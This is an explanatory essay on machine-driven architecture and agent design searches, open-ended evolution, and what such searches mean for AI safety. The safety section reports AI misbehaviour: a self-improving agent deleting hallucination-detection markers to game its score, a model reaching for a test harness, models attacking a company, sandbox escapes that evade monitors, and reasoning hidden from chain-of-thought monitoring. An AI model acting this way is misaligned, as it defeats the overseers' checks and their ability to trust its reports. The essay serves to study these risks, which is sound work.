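ALMA developed its designs with GPT-5-nano, so the second column shows that they also help a stronger model. On the puzzle game Baba Is AI, however, one human design scored 38.0% with GPT-5-mini, while ALMA's scored 33.3%. ALMA's best memory design for household tasks recorded where objects were and how rooms were laid out, while the one for Baba Is AI kept a library of strategies.

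ANML had the same aim as ALMA and a similar title. Its outer loop adjusted the parameters of a gate whose form people had fixed, whereas ALMA's outer loop writes the mechanism itself. Xiong and colleagues point out that their search space is a general-purpose programming language, so in theory it contains every possible memory design.

Here too, the search may not find a design even if the search space can express it. Building a memory from scratch was too inefficient, so Xiong and colleagues gave the meta agent a template, based on patterns they had seen in human designs, with one function for updating the memory and another for retrieving from it. They add that the language model writing the code may also limit what the search discovers.

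### The language model's training as a hidden search space

A language model can in principle write almost any program, so its training rarely rules a design out, but it does make some designs much more likely than others. By the same arithmetic as for random search, an idea with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 15% chance of appearing in 160 independent proposals, and an idea with a probability of one in a million has a 0.016% chance. The second idea is practically outside the search space, although no rule excludes it. Ericsson and colleagues had to choose a similar probability when they set up random sampling in einspace, but they could write it down and change it, whereas nobody can list the biases a language model has picked up from its training data.

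Several experiments suggest that these preferences narrow the search. Yoshimura and colleagues found that a language model asked to rewrite a network's code often produced familiar patterns. They then varied how much they relied on it, starting from a small network and measuring accuracy on 100 classes of photographs after one pass through the training data:

| How LLMasTool chose its edits | Accuracy |
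|---|---|
| Language model rewrites the code | 28.6% |
| Language model chooses among structured edits | 33.4% |
| Algorithm sets the direction, with prompts that follow or oppose the model's preferences | 34.0% |
| As above, plus prompts that leave the model little to decide | 36.2% |
| Full system, which also repeats and favours successful kinds of edit | 40.8% |

Accuracy rose as the algorithm took over more of the decisions. These tests were short and used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model might need less of such guidance. The system also still depended heavily on human work. When Yoshimura and colleagues replaced the modules taken from existing code with basic ones, the full system's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 33.2%.

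Other searches keep arriving at known ideas. Wijaya's agent rediscovered two techniques that were already standard in language models: gated layers and grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several attention heads share stored information. On Darcy Flow, three Claude models chose the same published kind of network. The best designs from Genesys include variants of two human designs, Mamba2 and RetNet. The successful methods in Prime Intellect's training contest also resembled ones in the literature.

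Human researchers also mostly recombine known parts, so this doesn't mean the designs are worthless. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 automated experiments on linear attention, a cheaper kind of attention for long texts, and report 105 new designs that advance the state of the art. The best improved on DeltaNet, an existing design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did. But the researchers had chosen linear attention as the subject, so these designs improve a known family rather than start a new one.

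In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) repeatedly trained a language model on its own best and most unusual networks. Over 22 rounds it produced 455 architectures that, according to their filter, were absent from the original collection. That count doesn't settle whether machines can design the search space, since a network can be missing from the collection and still be made of familiar parts. The method is relevant to the regress because the outer loop changes which designs the model is likely to propose, although people still write the filter and the score that determine what it learns from.

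Researchers have tried to limit how much models rely on memory. Yu and colleagues hid the names of the datasets from EvoTreeNAD's agents. Jeong and colleagues did the same for seven of their tasks, and the model correctly guessed the subject of only one, the chess positions. Hiding the names makes a model less likely to recall the winning network for a benchmark, but it can still draw on what it learned about good image classifiers in training.

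Taking away the papers an agent can consult doesn't solve this problem. Over the first 300 designs, Genesys improved its average score by 4.10 percentage points with its library and by 3.37 without it. Even without the library, Genesys could still use everything its language model had learned about architectures during training. A better test would be to train a model only on text written before a particular invention, such as attention, and check whether a search with that model arrives at it.

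### Who designed the models in use?

Most of these experiments used networks with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than leading language models. Published descriptions of larger models usually give the architecture in detail, but readers cannot tell from an architecture who or what chose it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the attention layers of models released up to August 2026. Many of these models are hybrids, in which most layers use a mechanism that needs less computation and a few use full attention. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 have three lower-computation layers for every full-attention layer, and MiMo-V2-Flash has five.

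Such round ratios look like human choices, and some evidence supports this. *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated search for hybrid layouts because earlier researchers had explored them by hand. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) makes such a comparison by hand, testing three ratios of a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet to full attention: one to one, three to one, and seven to one. At 1 billion parameters, three to one gave the lowest loss on mathematics and question answering, and one to one was slightly better on code. People can design a search over a handful of ratios without a machine, but a machine could also have found a round ratio.

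Developers also reuse designs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters, is a larger version of Nemotron 3 Super with the same architecture. Soofi S, a German and English model, uses the layout of Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, with 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). A good layout found once can therefore spread to many models, so the number of models that use it is weak evidence of how it was found.

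Some machine-chosen structure has reached practical use. MobileNetV3, a 2019 image network for phones, came from a combination of automated search and human adjustment. In 2025, NVIDIA released language models made with Puzzle, a search method that chooses more efficient replacements for some of the layers in an existing Llama model. Both are examples of conventional architecture search, because people defined the options that the machine searched.

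Companies say more about AI's role in development as a whole. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organisational investment.

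Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave AI more credit a month later. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in a few weeks or they refer to different kinds of contribution. Neither identifies a machine-designed architecture.

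OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). From this record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Better data, more computation, a better optimizer or a better architecture could each have contributed, and any of these could have come from people, AI systems or both. Separating these contributions would take an experiment like Wijaya's at the scale of a leading model and a record of who proposed each change.

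## Can a search keep producing things its designers did not foresee?

Language models that run a search can write almost any program, but most of these searches return to familiar designs, and all of them optimize a score set by a person. Evolution on Earth has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without a final goal, while ordinary evolutionary algorithms usually settle on one solution or get stuck within days. Researchers who study open-ended search try to explain this difference.

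### Two definitions

In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) use the term for a single process that keeps inventing new and increasingly complex things almost without end. They treat it as a matter of degree and doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. Bicycle gears, for example, are an innovation only where there are hills and people who want to climb them. Researchers have tried objective measures since 1992. A simulated world called Geb passed the most demanding of the early tests, but it looked nothing like nature to anyone watching.

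Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the point of view into a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, which may be pictures, programs or game strategies. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

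- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The first condition is that something harder to predict always lies further ahead, and the second is that seeing more of the past always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

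The definition also admits some dull systems, such as a counter that moves up or down by 1 on each coin toss. After t tosses, the best guess for its position at toss T is its present position, and the average squared error of that guess is T − t. This error grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the counter passes both tests. Hughes and colleagues define what is interesting by the observer's choice of error measure. For example, an observer who cared only about the counter's rule would soon have nothing left to learn.

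The two definitions give different results for AlphaGo, the program that learned Go partly by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, though narrow, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Stanley and colleagues want the most powerful systems to produce new problems as well as new solutions, and AlphaGo worked only on Go. Clune remarks that no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

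Hughes and colleagues allow that a system may be open-ended only over a limited time horizon. They describe AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, as open-ended for about a month, after which its new abilities began to level off.

### Why aiming at the goal can fail

A search that always moves towards higher scores can fail when the score is deceptive, meaning it rewards steps in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot stands two metres from its goal with a wall in between, and the only way round first leads ten metres away. If the score is closeness to the goal, a robot that sets out on the right path scores lower than one that pushes against the wall.

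The intermediate results that lead to a goal are called stepping stones, and they often look nothing like the goal. Clune's example is the microwave oven, which came from radar research. Nobody would have invented it by rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster.

Novelty search, introduced by Lehman and Stanley, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already seen. A common measure of novelty is the average distance to the k most similar earlier behaviours. If k is 2 and earlier robots ended their runs 1, 2 and 2 metres along the path, a new robot that stops at 2 metres scores 0, and one that reaches 6 metres scores 4. The measure has to compare behaviours rather than network weights, because many different weights make a robot fall over in the same way. Stanley and colleagues report that in one experiment with simulated two-legged robots, novelty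 search produced better walkers on average than a search that selected for walking.

A search that rewards only novelty doesn't select for robots that do anything well. Quality-diversity methods also select for performance within each niche. They might group robots by height and weight, for instance, and keep the fastest robot in each group. If a slightly altered copy of a tall robot is short and faster than the best short robot so far, the copy takes that robot's place. A design that has stopped improving in one niche can therefore lead to better designs by way of another. One such method built a repertoire of gaits that let a damaged robot walk again within a minute or two.

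A person still chooses what counts as a different behaviour, and the setting may allow few differences worth finding. Stanley and colleagues expect both kinds of method to stop producing anything interesting within days of starting, because there are only so many sensible ways to walk, or places in a maze to visit.

### POET and the limits of an obstacle course

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an algorithm that Clune and others published in 2019, invents both problems and their solutions. Each problem is an obstacle course described by a short list of numbers, and each course has its own network that controls a robot. POET starts with an easy course. Once the network can get the robot across well enough, POET copies the course, changes it slightly and tries the existing networks on the new version. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them, and gives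 it a copy of the network that did best. Training on the old courses continues in parallel.

POET also moved robots between courses. A robot trained on another course often replaced one that had stopped improving, and went on to do much better. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's robots eventually solved courses that robots trained directly on those courses could not.

POET described each course with numbers that set only the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of its ground, so it could never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its robots can cross every terrain those numbers allow.

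Removing the limit on size would still leave open whether a search can keep producing things its designers did not foresee. Stanley and colleagues discuss a related system in which mazes evolve together with the robots that solve them. They suggest that it might produce mazes the size of the solar system if it ran for a billion years, but they are unsure whether this would satisfy the field's more ambitious aims.

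Clune proposes to remove the limit on the kinds of environment a search can produce by using an encoding that can express any possible learning environment. He calls such an encoding Darwin-complete, by analogy with Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation. His candidate is a generative teaching network, which produces the training data, or the whole environment, for a second network. In an early test, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from generated images than from real ones, although people could make no sense of the generated images. The test shows that the encoding can produce effective training data, but because the target was fixed, it does not show that the encoding can keep producing new environments.

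Clune also worries that such networks may be too expressive, leaving a space too vast to search. He suggests confining environments to a physics simulator, which would make useful ones easier to find and their lessons more relevant to our world, but would also mean that a person again limits what the search can produce. The same trade-off applies to the materials used to build a learner. A general programming language can express any kind of unit or learning rule, but AutoML-Zero's search using basic arithmetic suggests that random programs would rarely be useful.

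### Three kinds of novelty

Whether a result is new in kind depends on how we described the system beforehand. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) notes that open-ended evolution comes in different kinds, and *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) distinguishes three. Taylor starts from a model, which describes the system's possible parts and settings, and a meta-model, which contains the concepts used to write such models. The last column of the table below applies his scheme to networks.

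| Novelty | What must change | Taylor's example from simulated creatures | A counterpart in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing | Limbs of a new length | A new arrangement of listed layers |
| Expansive | The model | Legs, where creatures had only slithered | A new activation function |
| Transformational | The meta-model | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land | Weights that change during a task, where all had stayed fixed |

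A search over an architecture space such as NAS-Bench-201 can reach only exploratory novelty, since its 15,625 cells are all combinations of five listed operations. A search over unit types can go further. The activation functions that Schrodi and colleagues found were expansive compared with a textbook list of sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, but only exploratory compared with their own grammar of mathematical operations.

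A search over code can in principle reach all three kinds if the starting description is narrower than the programming language. For example, it could add a plasticity rule to a network that had none. In practice, the agents that rewrote training programs have mostly reinvented mechanisms people already used, such as gated layers.

Taylor argues that the usual topics of evolutionary theory, such as mutation, selection and arms races between species, explain only exploratory novelty. The other two kinds of novelty, he says, depend on the building blocks and the laws of the world they inhabit.

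A search may keep producing things its designers did not foresee if its parts have several properties at once, because a part selected for one property can later prove useful for another. Most simulated worlds lack such parts. In neural networks, ANML's gate is at least a modest example, because multiplying a unit's activity also changes how much the unit's connections learn.

The other is for the materials to combine in ways that create new functions. Instructions joined in the right order make an algorithm, whereas batteries joined in a row only make a stronger battery. Taylor groups neural networks with the instructions. If he is right, better search strategies alone will not get an architecture search beyond exploratory novelty, and the choice of materials matters more than competition on a shared benchmark suggests.

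### A box of bricks

Suppose a builder has an unlimited supply of ten kinds of wooden brick. Every model that can be made from them is possible from the start, and building one does not add to the list. But suppose the builder moves one brick at a time and may keep only models that stand up. An arch collapses unless its last brick is in place, so the builder cannot build it directly. The builder must first build a support, lay the arch over it and then take the support away, even though the support is no use as a bridge.

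Finished models can also become parts. Suppose a castle needs four identical turrets, each made of five bricks in a certain order. A builder who picks at random from ten kinds of brick has one chance in 10⁵ of making a turret, and one in 10²⁰ of making four in a row. If the builder can put a finished turret back in the box as an eleventh kind of piece, the chance of picking it four times in a row is one in 11⁴, or 14,641. Finding the first turret and then the castle now takes about 115,000 attempts on average instead of 10²⁰, so a castle that was always possible becomes likely to be built.

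Reusing partial designs saves search effort only if a person or a rule recognises which parts are worth keeping before the full design exists. The search also cannot produce a capability that no combination of its building blocks provides, so somebody has to add a new building block to the search space to make that capability possible.

People who say that a universal language already contains everything are thinking of the list of possible models. On their view, a search adds nothing new when it writes a program, because the language could already express it. Taylor says something similar about biology, where "the extra space was always there" in the laws of physics and chemistry. A transformational novelty shows that our description was too narrow.

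The other view is about what a search can reach from its current position. *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (2021) takes this view, arguing that new phenomena and new compositions let evolving systems expand their search spaces.

The first claim is true of every search in every universal language, so it cannot explain why one search stalls and another continues. The second claim can be tested. If stepping stones matter, a search that discards its old designs should do worse. If later designs reuse newly found parts, early discoveries should speed up later ones.

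### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, a separate language model read the logs of an agent's failed tasks and suggested an improvement, which the agent wrote into its own code. The system tested the new agent and, if it could still edit code, added it to an archive, much as ALMA did with its memory designs. Agents could rewrite their tools, prompts and working methods. The language model's weights, the benchmarks and the rules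 for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed.

That rule gives each agent a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen.

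The system ran on parts of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
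| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the drop to 23.0% as confirmation that exploring from an archive is essential. But without an archive, one bad change also spoils everything built on it. Going back to the best agent recovers 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 on Polyglot. The remaining 10.3 and 8 points are a better estimate of what the search gains by branching from agents that are not the best. Even these estimates are uncertain. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and the researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

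The history of the best SWE-bench agent also supports the case for stepping stones. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that always built on the top scorer would have passed over them.

Some of the new parts were useful beyond the setting that produced them. The agents learned to edit a few lines instead of a whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to take earlier attempts into account. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, gaining little more than one point over the starting agent with either of the two other models tried.

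People who build coding agents would recognise all these improvements. The improvements are expansive at most, because they add new tools and methods to a description that already allows for both.

### Rewriting the rewriter

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. This is plausible when the task is coding, but learning to write better poetry does not make an agent better at changing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that can rewrite both. They chose this over adding another level on top, which would itself be fixed.

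They tried it on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on designing rewards for training a four-legged robot. The figures are medians of five runs on test tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| With a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
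| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores of 0.0 make the contrast look larger than it is. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one. Without an archive, the 95% confidence interval for paper review ran from 0.0 to 0.560. The lead over the hand-adapted system is not statistically significant.

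The robot task had a deceptive score, the kind of problem novelty search was meant to overcome. The agents had practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on finding a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Jumping scores better than standing tall, which is an obvious answer. The hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often stopped at standing tall.

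A transfer experiment tests the claim about new parts more directly. The researchers gave hyperagents from these two tasks 50 rounds, with their improvement procedures fixed, to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score rose by 0.630, whereas the original improvement procedure achieved no gain. Transferring only the evolved procedure gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task-solver gave 0.100. Among other things, the evolved procedure had acquired a record of past scores and a memory for its own conclusions, neither of which is specific to reviewing papers or training robots.

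This is good evidence that a search can build parts that speed up later searches, but weaker evidence that those parts lead to anything new. With enough time, the search did about as well without the inherited parts. When the researchers let the improvement procedure keep evolving for 200 rounds, hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.610 and transferred ones reached 0.640, a difference that could be due to chance.

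*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems of this type "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more careful, saying that their results do not yet establish unbounded improvement. In their main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the tasks, the scoring, the underlying language model or the way the system chose parents.

Other successors leave the same things fixed and make better use of the archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the archive as evidence for what to change. Its system can show an agent two of its own attempts, to reveal a recurring weakness, or another lineage's attempt at a task the agent failed. The system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the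 program around the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same program then reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A score of 96.9% leaves almost no room to measure further improvement on the benchmark. The original Darwin Gödel Machine would also stop choosing an agent as a parent once it had a perfect score. To continue, such a system would need new tasks. POET could generate its own tasks, but only from gaps, stumps and rough ground. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, but someone would first have to decide how to encode the tasks.

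## What does machine-made structure mean for safety?

Clune thinks his own route to general AI is more dangerous than building it by hand. In the 2019 paper that proposed AI-GAs, he warns that an open-ended process could take off suddenly once someone combined the right ingredients with enough computation, though he considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs. He also thinks the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values, because researchers would set up incentives instead of building the system piece by piece. A simulated world that copied nature's competition might reward violence and deception, and some organisations might use one anyway if it seemed faster. The resulting AI would probably be a large black box. Clune also worries that the simulated agents might suffer, since the evolution of human intelligence involved enormous animal suffering.

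He still wants more research on this route. He believes that technology does more good than harm, though he allows that AI could be an exception. He also argues that society is better off knowing about the route, and that someone will take it if it is the fastest. Those last two points are good reasons to publish the risks, but weaker reasons to fund the work, since funding would speed it up. As he acknowledges, the case for funding depends mostly on his judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

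### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search without ruining it. They imagine a society that shares every scientific finding freely, including how to make weapons, and another in which a central agency controls all research and little gets discovered. Someone running an open-ended search must choose a point between these extremes and can influence what the search produces only indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy.

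Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring predictability by running a search for a while, copying its state, and continuing the copies with different random seeds. If the copies soon produce very different results, designers have little hope of forecasting them.

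*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. The novelty condition in that definition guarantees that a system will keep producing things that are harder to predict, so a safety check on today's product may not cover later ones. This follows from the definition, but unpredictable products need not be harmful. The coin-toss counter, for example, meets the novelty condition and is harmless. The argument matters for searches that can produce something dangerous, such as agents that write and run programs.

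Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must reduce the third. They don't prove this, and a more accurate safety check that uses fewer resources might improve all three. They acknowledge that open-ended methods can help safety, for instance by inventing varied attacks to test a model.

Their main concern is systems without a fixed objective. Most searches that design networks and agents today have a fixed objective, usually a benchmark score, and this causes a different problem.

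### Designs that exploit the score

A search keeps designs that score well for any reason, including luck. Suppose 100 designs all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best measured accuracy will be about 82.5% on average. With 10,000 designs it will be nearly 84%, although the winner's true accuracy is still 80%.

Other designs exploit a regularity in the test, as did the step-size expressions in AutoML-Zero, which worked only on the small search tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more worrying case. Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have run a tool, and one agent improved its score by removing the markers used to detect such claims.

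The detector's markers were inside the code the agent could edit, so they were effectively part of the search space. Moving the whole test outside that code would prevent this trick, but a capable agent may try to reach a test that is supposed to be out of bounds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that was given a cybersecurity test made unsolvable by a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. It did no damage, and it was a trained model rather than the product of a design search, but the case suggests that a search using such models needs real security around its scorer.

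### An inner learner with its own aims

Even an accurate score may not determine what goal the winning design pursues. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agent pursues, all of which can differ. They adapt this distinction partly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019), which considers training that produces a system with its own objective. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who want sweet food and use birth control.

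The neuromodulated networks of Miconi and colleagues produce the signal that controls their own learning. Suppose every training maze has a lamp beside the food. A network whose signal rises at the lamp strengthens the same connections as one whose signal rises at the food, so the outer loop gives both the same score. In a new maze where the lamp and the food are in different places, the first network will learn the way to the lamp instead of the food.

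Something similar has happened in ordinary reinforcement learning. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which the coin they had to collect was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Varying the coin's position during training helps, but researchers can't vary everything that might change later.

This problem remains unsolved in current models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and writes that there is no satisfactory theory of it. Pachocki gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. The models kept to a limit against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. The incident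 shows that trained values can fail to carry over to a new situation. It is weaker evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' idea, because a model can break a rule without having a separate objective of its own.

Ecoffet and colleagues add that such a divergence can be good. They argue that art, justice and much else of moral worth exist because people do more than maximise their number of descendants. But one favourable result from evolution gives little reason to expect that another search will produce agents that care about people.

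### Can people understand a structure nobody chose?

Researchers could catch more of these problems if they understood the designs. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that methods for interpreting networks often need manual analysis and suit particular architectures, so they may not work on a new architecture invented by a search. Neuroscientists have not yet reverse-engineered the brain, which is also the product of a search. But Clune notes that ordinary networks are already very hard to understand, so the extra difficulty may not matter.

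Machine-made structure could also be easier to understand. ANML's gated features were sparse, so there are fewer active units to examine for each input. In GaTaP, tasks that shared a digit had more similar gates, so comparing gates gives some information about how the tasks were related. When a search writes code, people can read the result. They could recognise most of the techniques in AutoML-Zero's best program, and they could see that ALMA's memory for household tasks recorded where objects were.

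But a clear pattern can mislead. ANML's gate, for example, looked essential until Frati and colleagues removed it and found that it wasn't. None of these experiments measured whether people understood a learned structure better than a hand-made one, so the idea that learned sparsity or modularity would improve safety is plausible but untested.

### Ruling a design out or marking it down

People choose the search space, so they can put safety requirements there. They can also put them in the score, by subtracting points from designs that break a rule. The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a search compares three designs and subtracts 10 points from any that reason in a way people can't follow:

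| Design | Accuracy | Can people follow its reasoning? | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Yes | 80 |
| B | 88 | No | 78 |
| C | 93 | No | 83 |

The penalty is large enough to reject B but not C, so the search returns C. If the search space had excluded unreadable designs, the search would have returned A, giving up 13 points of accuracy. A penalty of more than 20 points would also guarantee A, because accuracy can't go above 100. If a score has no upper limit, as in some games, a high enough score can outweigh any fixed penalty.

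A penalty also requires testing the design first. Ecoffet and colleagues raise the problem of "selective discovery", which means finding good designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, they suggest searching for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.

Excluding a design works best when the search space cannot express it. For example, the cells in NAS-Bench-201 cannot contain loops, because connections run only from earlier nodes to later ones. If people instead rely on a filter to reject forbidden designs, the search may find ones that the filter misses. A filter that misses 1% of violations will let through about 100 of 10,000 forbidden designs, and the search will keep whichever of these scores best. Searches over general-purpose code have to rely mostly on filters and on isolating the programs they run, because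 the language can express almost anything.

Sheth and colleagues suggest rejecting or penalising unsafe behaviour during the search and setting a budget for how much each product may differ from the last. The budget gives people time to check each change, but it does not limit the total change. If every step replaces a random 5% of a program, less than 1% of the original will be left after 100 steps.

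A network can sometimes reproduce what an excluded part does by combining other parts. For example, a ReLU network can approximate a sine wave without a sine unit. Enforcing a requirement about behaviour therefore takes tests as well as a restricted search space.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models write these steps down because a single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation. Architecture therefore affects how much a model needs to write.

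A looped transformer can do more before it writes anything, because it sends its activations through the same block of layers several times. If a network has L layers and runs a block of b of them r times, the number of layers it applies in sequence for each token is

L + (r − 1)b.

If a 60-layer network runs a block of 20 of its layers four times, it applies 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 layers. The extra passes produce lists of numbers that people cannot read.

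In September 2026, Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* described the reaction to reports that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki, quoted in *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

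Models have nevertheless become much better at solving problems without writing out their steps, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The forecasters who made this estimate had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

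Watching a model's actions does not fully replace reading its reasoning. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

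It is unclear whether a search that scored only performance would preserve written reasoning. The closest evidence comes from training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Neither tested an architecture search, so what follows is an inference.

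A search for lower perplexity would probably produce models that can do more without writing out their reasoning, even if nobody intended it. This effect would be stronger if the score also penalized computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but takes more computation to run. A search that penalized computation would select the larger model. It would keep written reasoning only where the improvement in score exceeded the penalty. Most current searches would not reveal this loss of written reasoning, because they test small networks that do not reason in text.

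*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. In an architecture search, developers could use the formula above to cap the number of layers applied per token. A cap of 100 would exclude the looped network in the example, however well it scored.

A cap on depth would deal with only part of the problem, because a model within the cap could still leave the important steps out of its text. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning, and models are getting better at controlling what they write.

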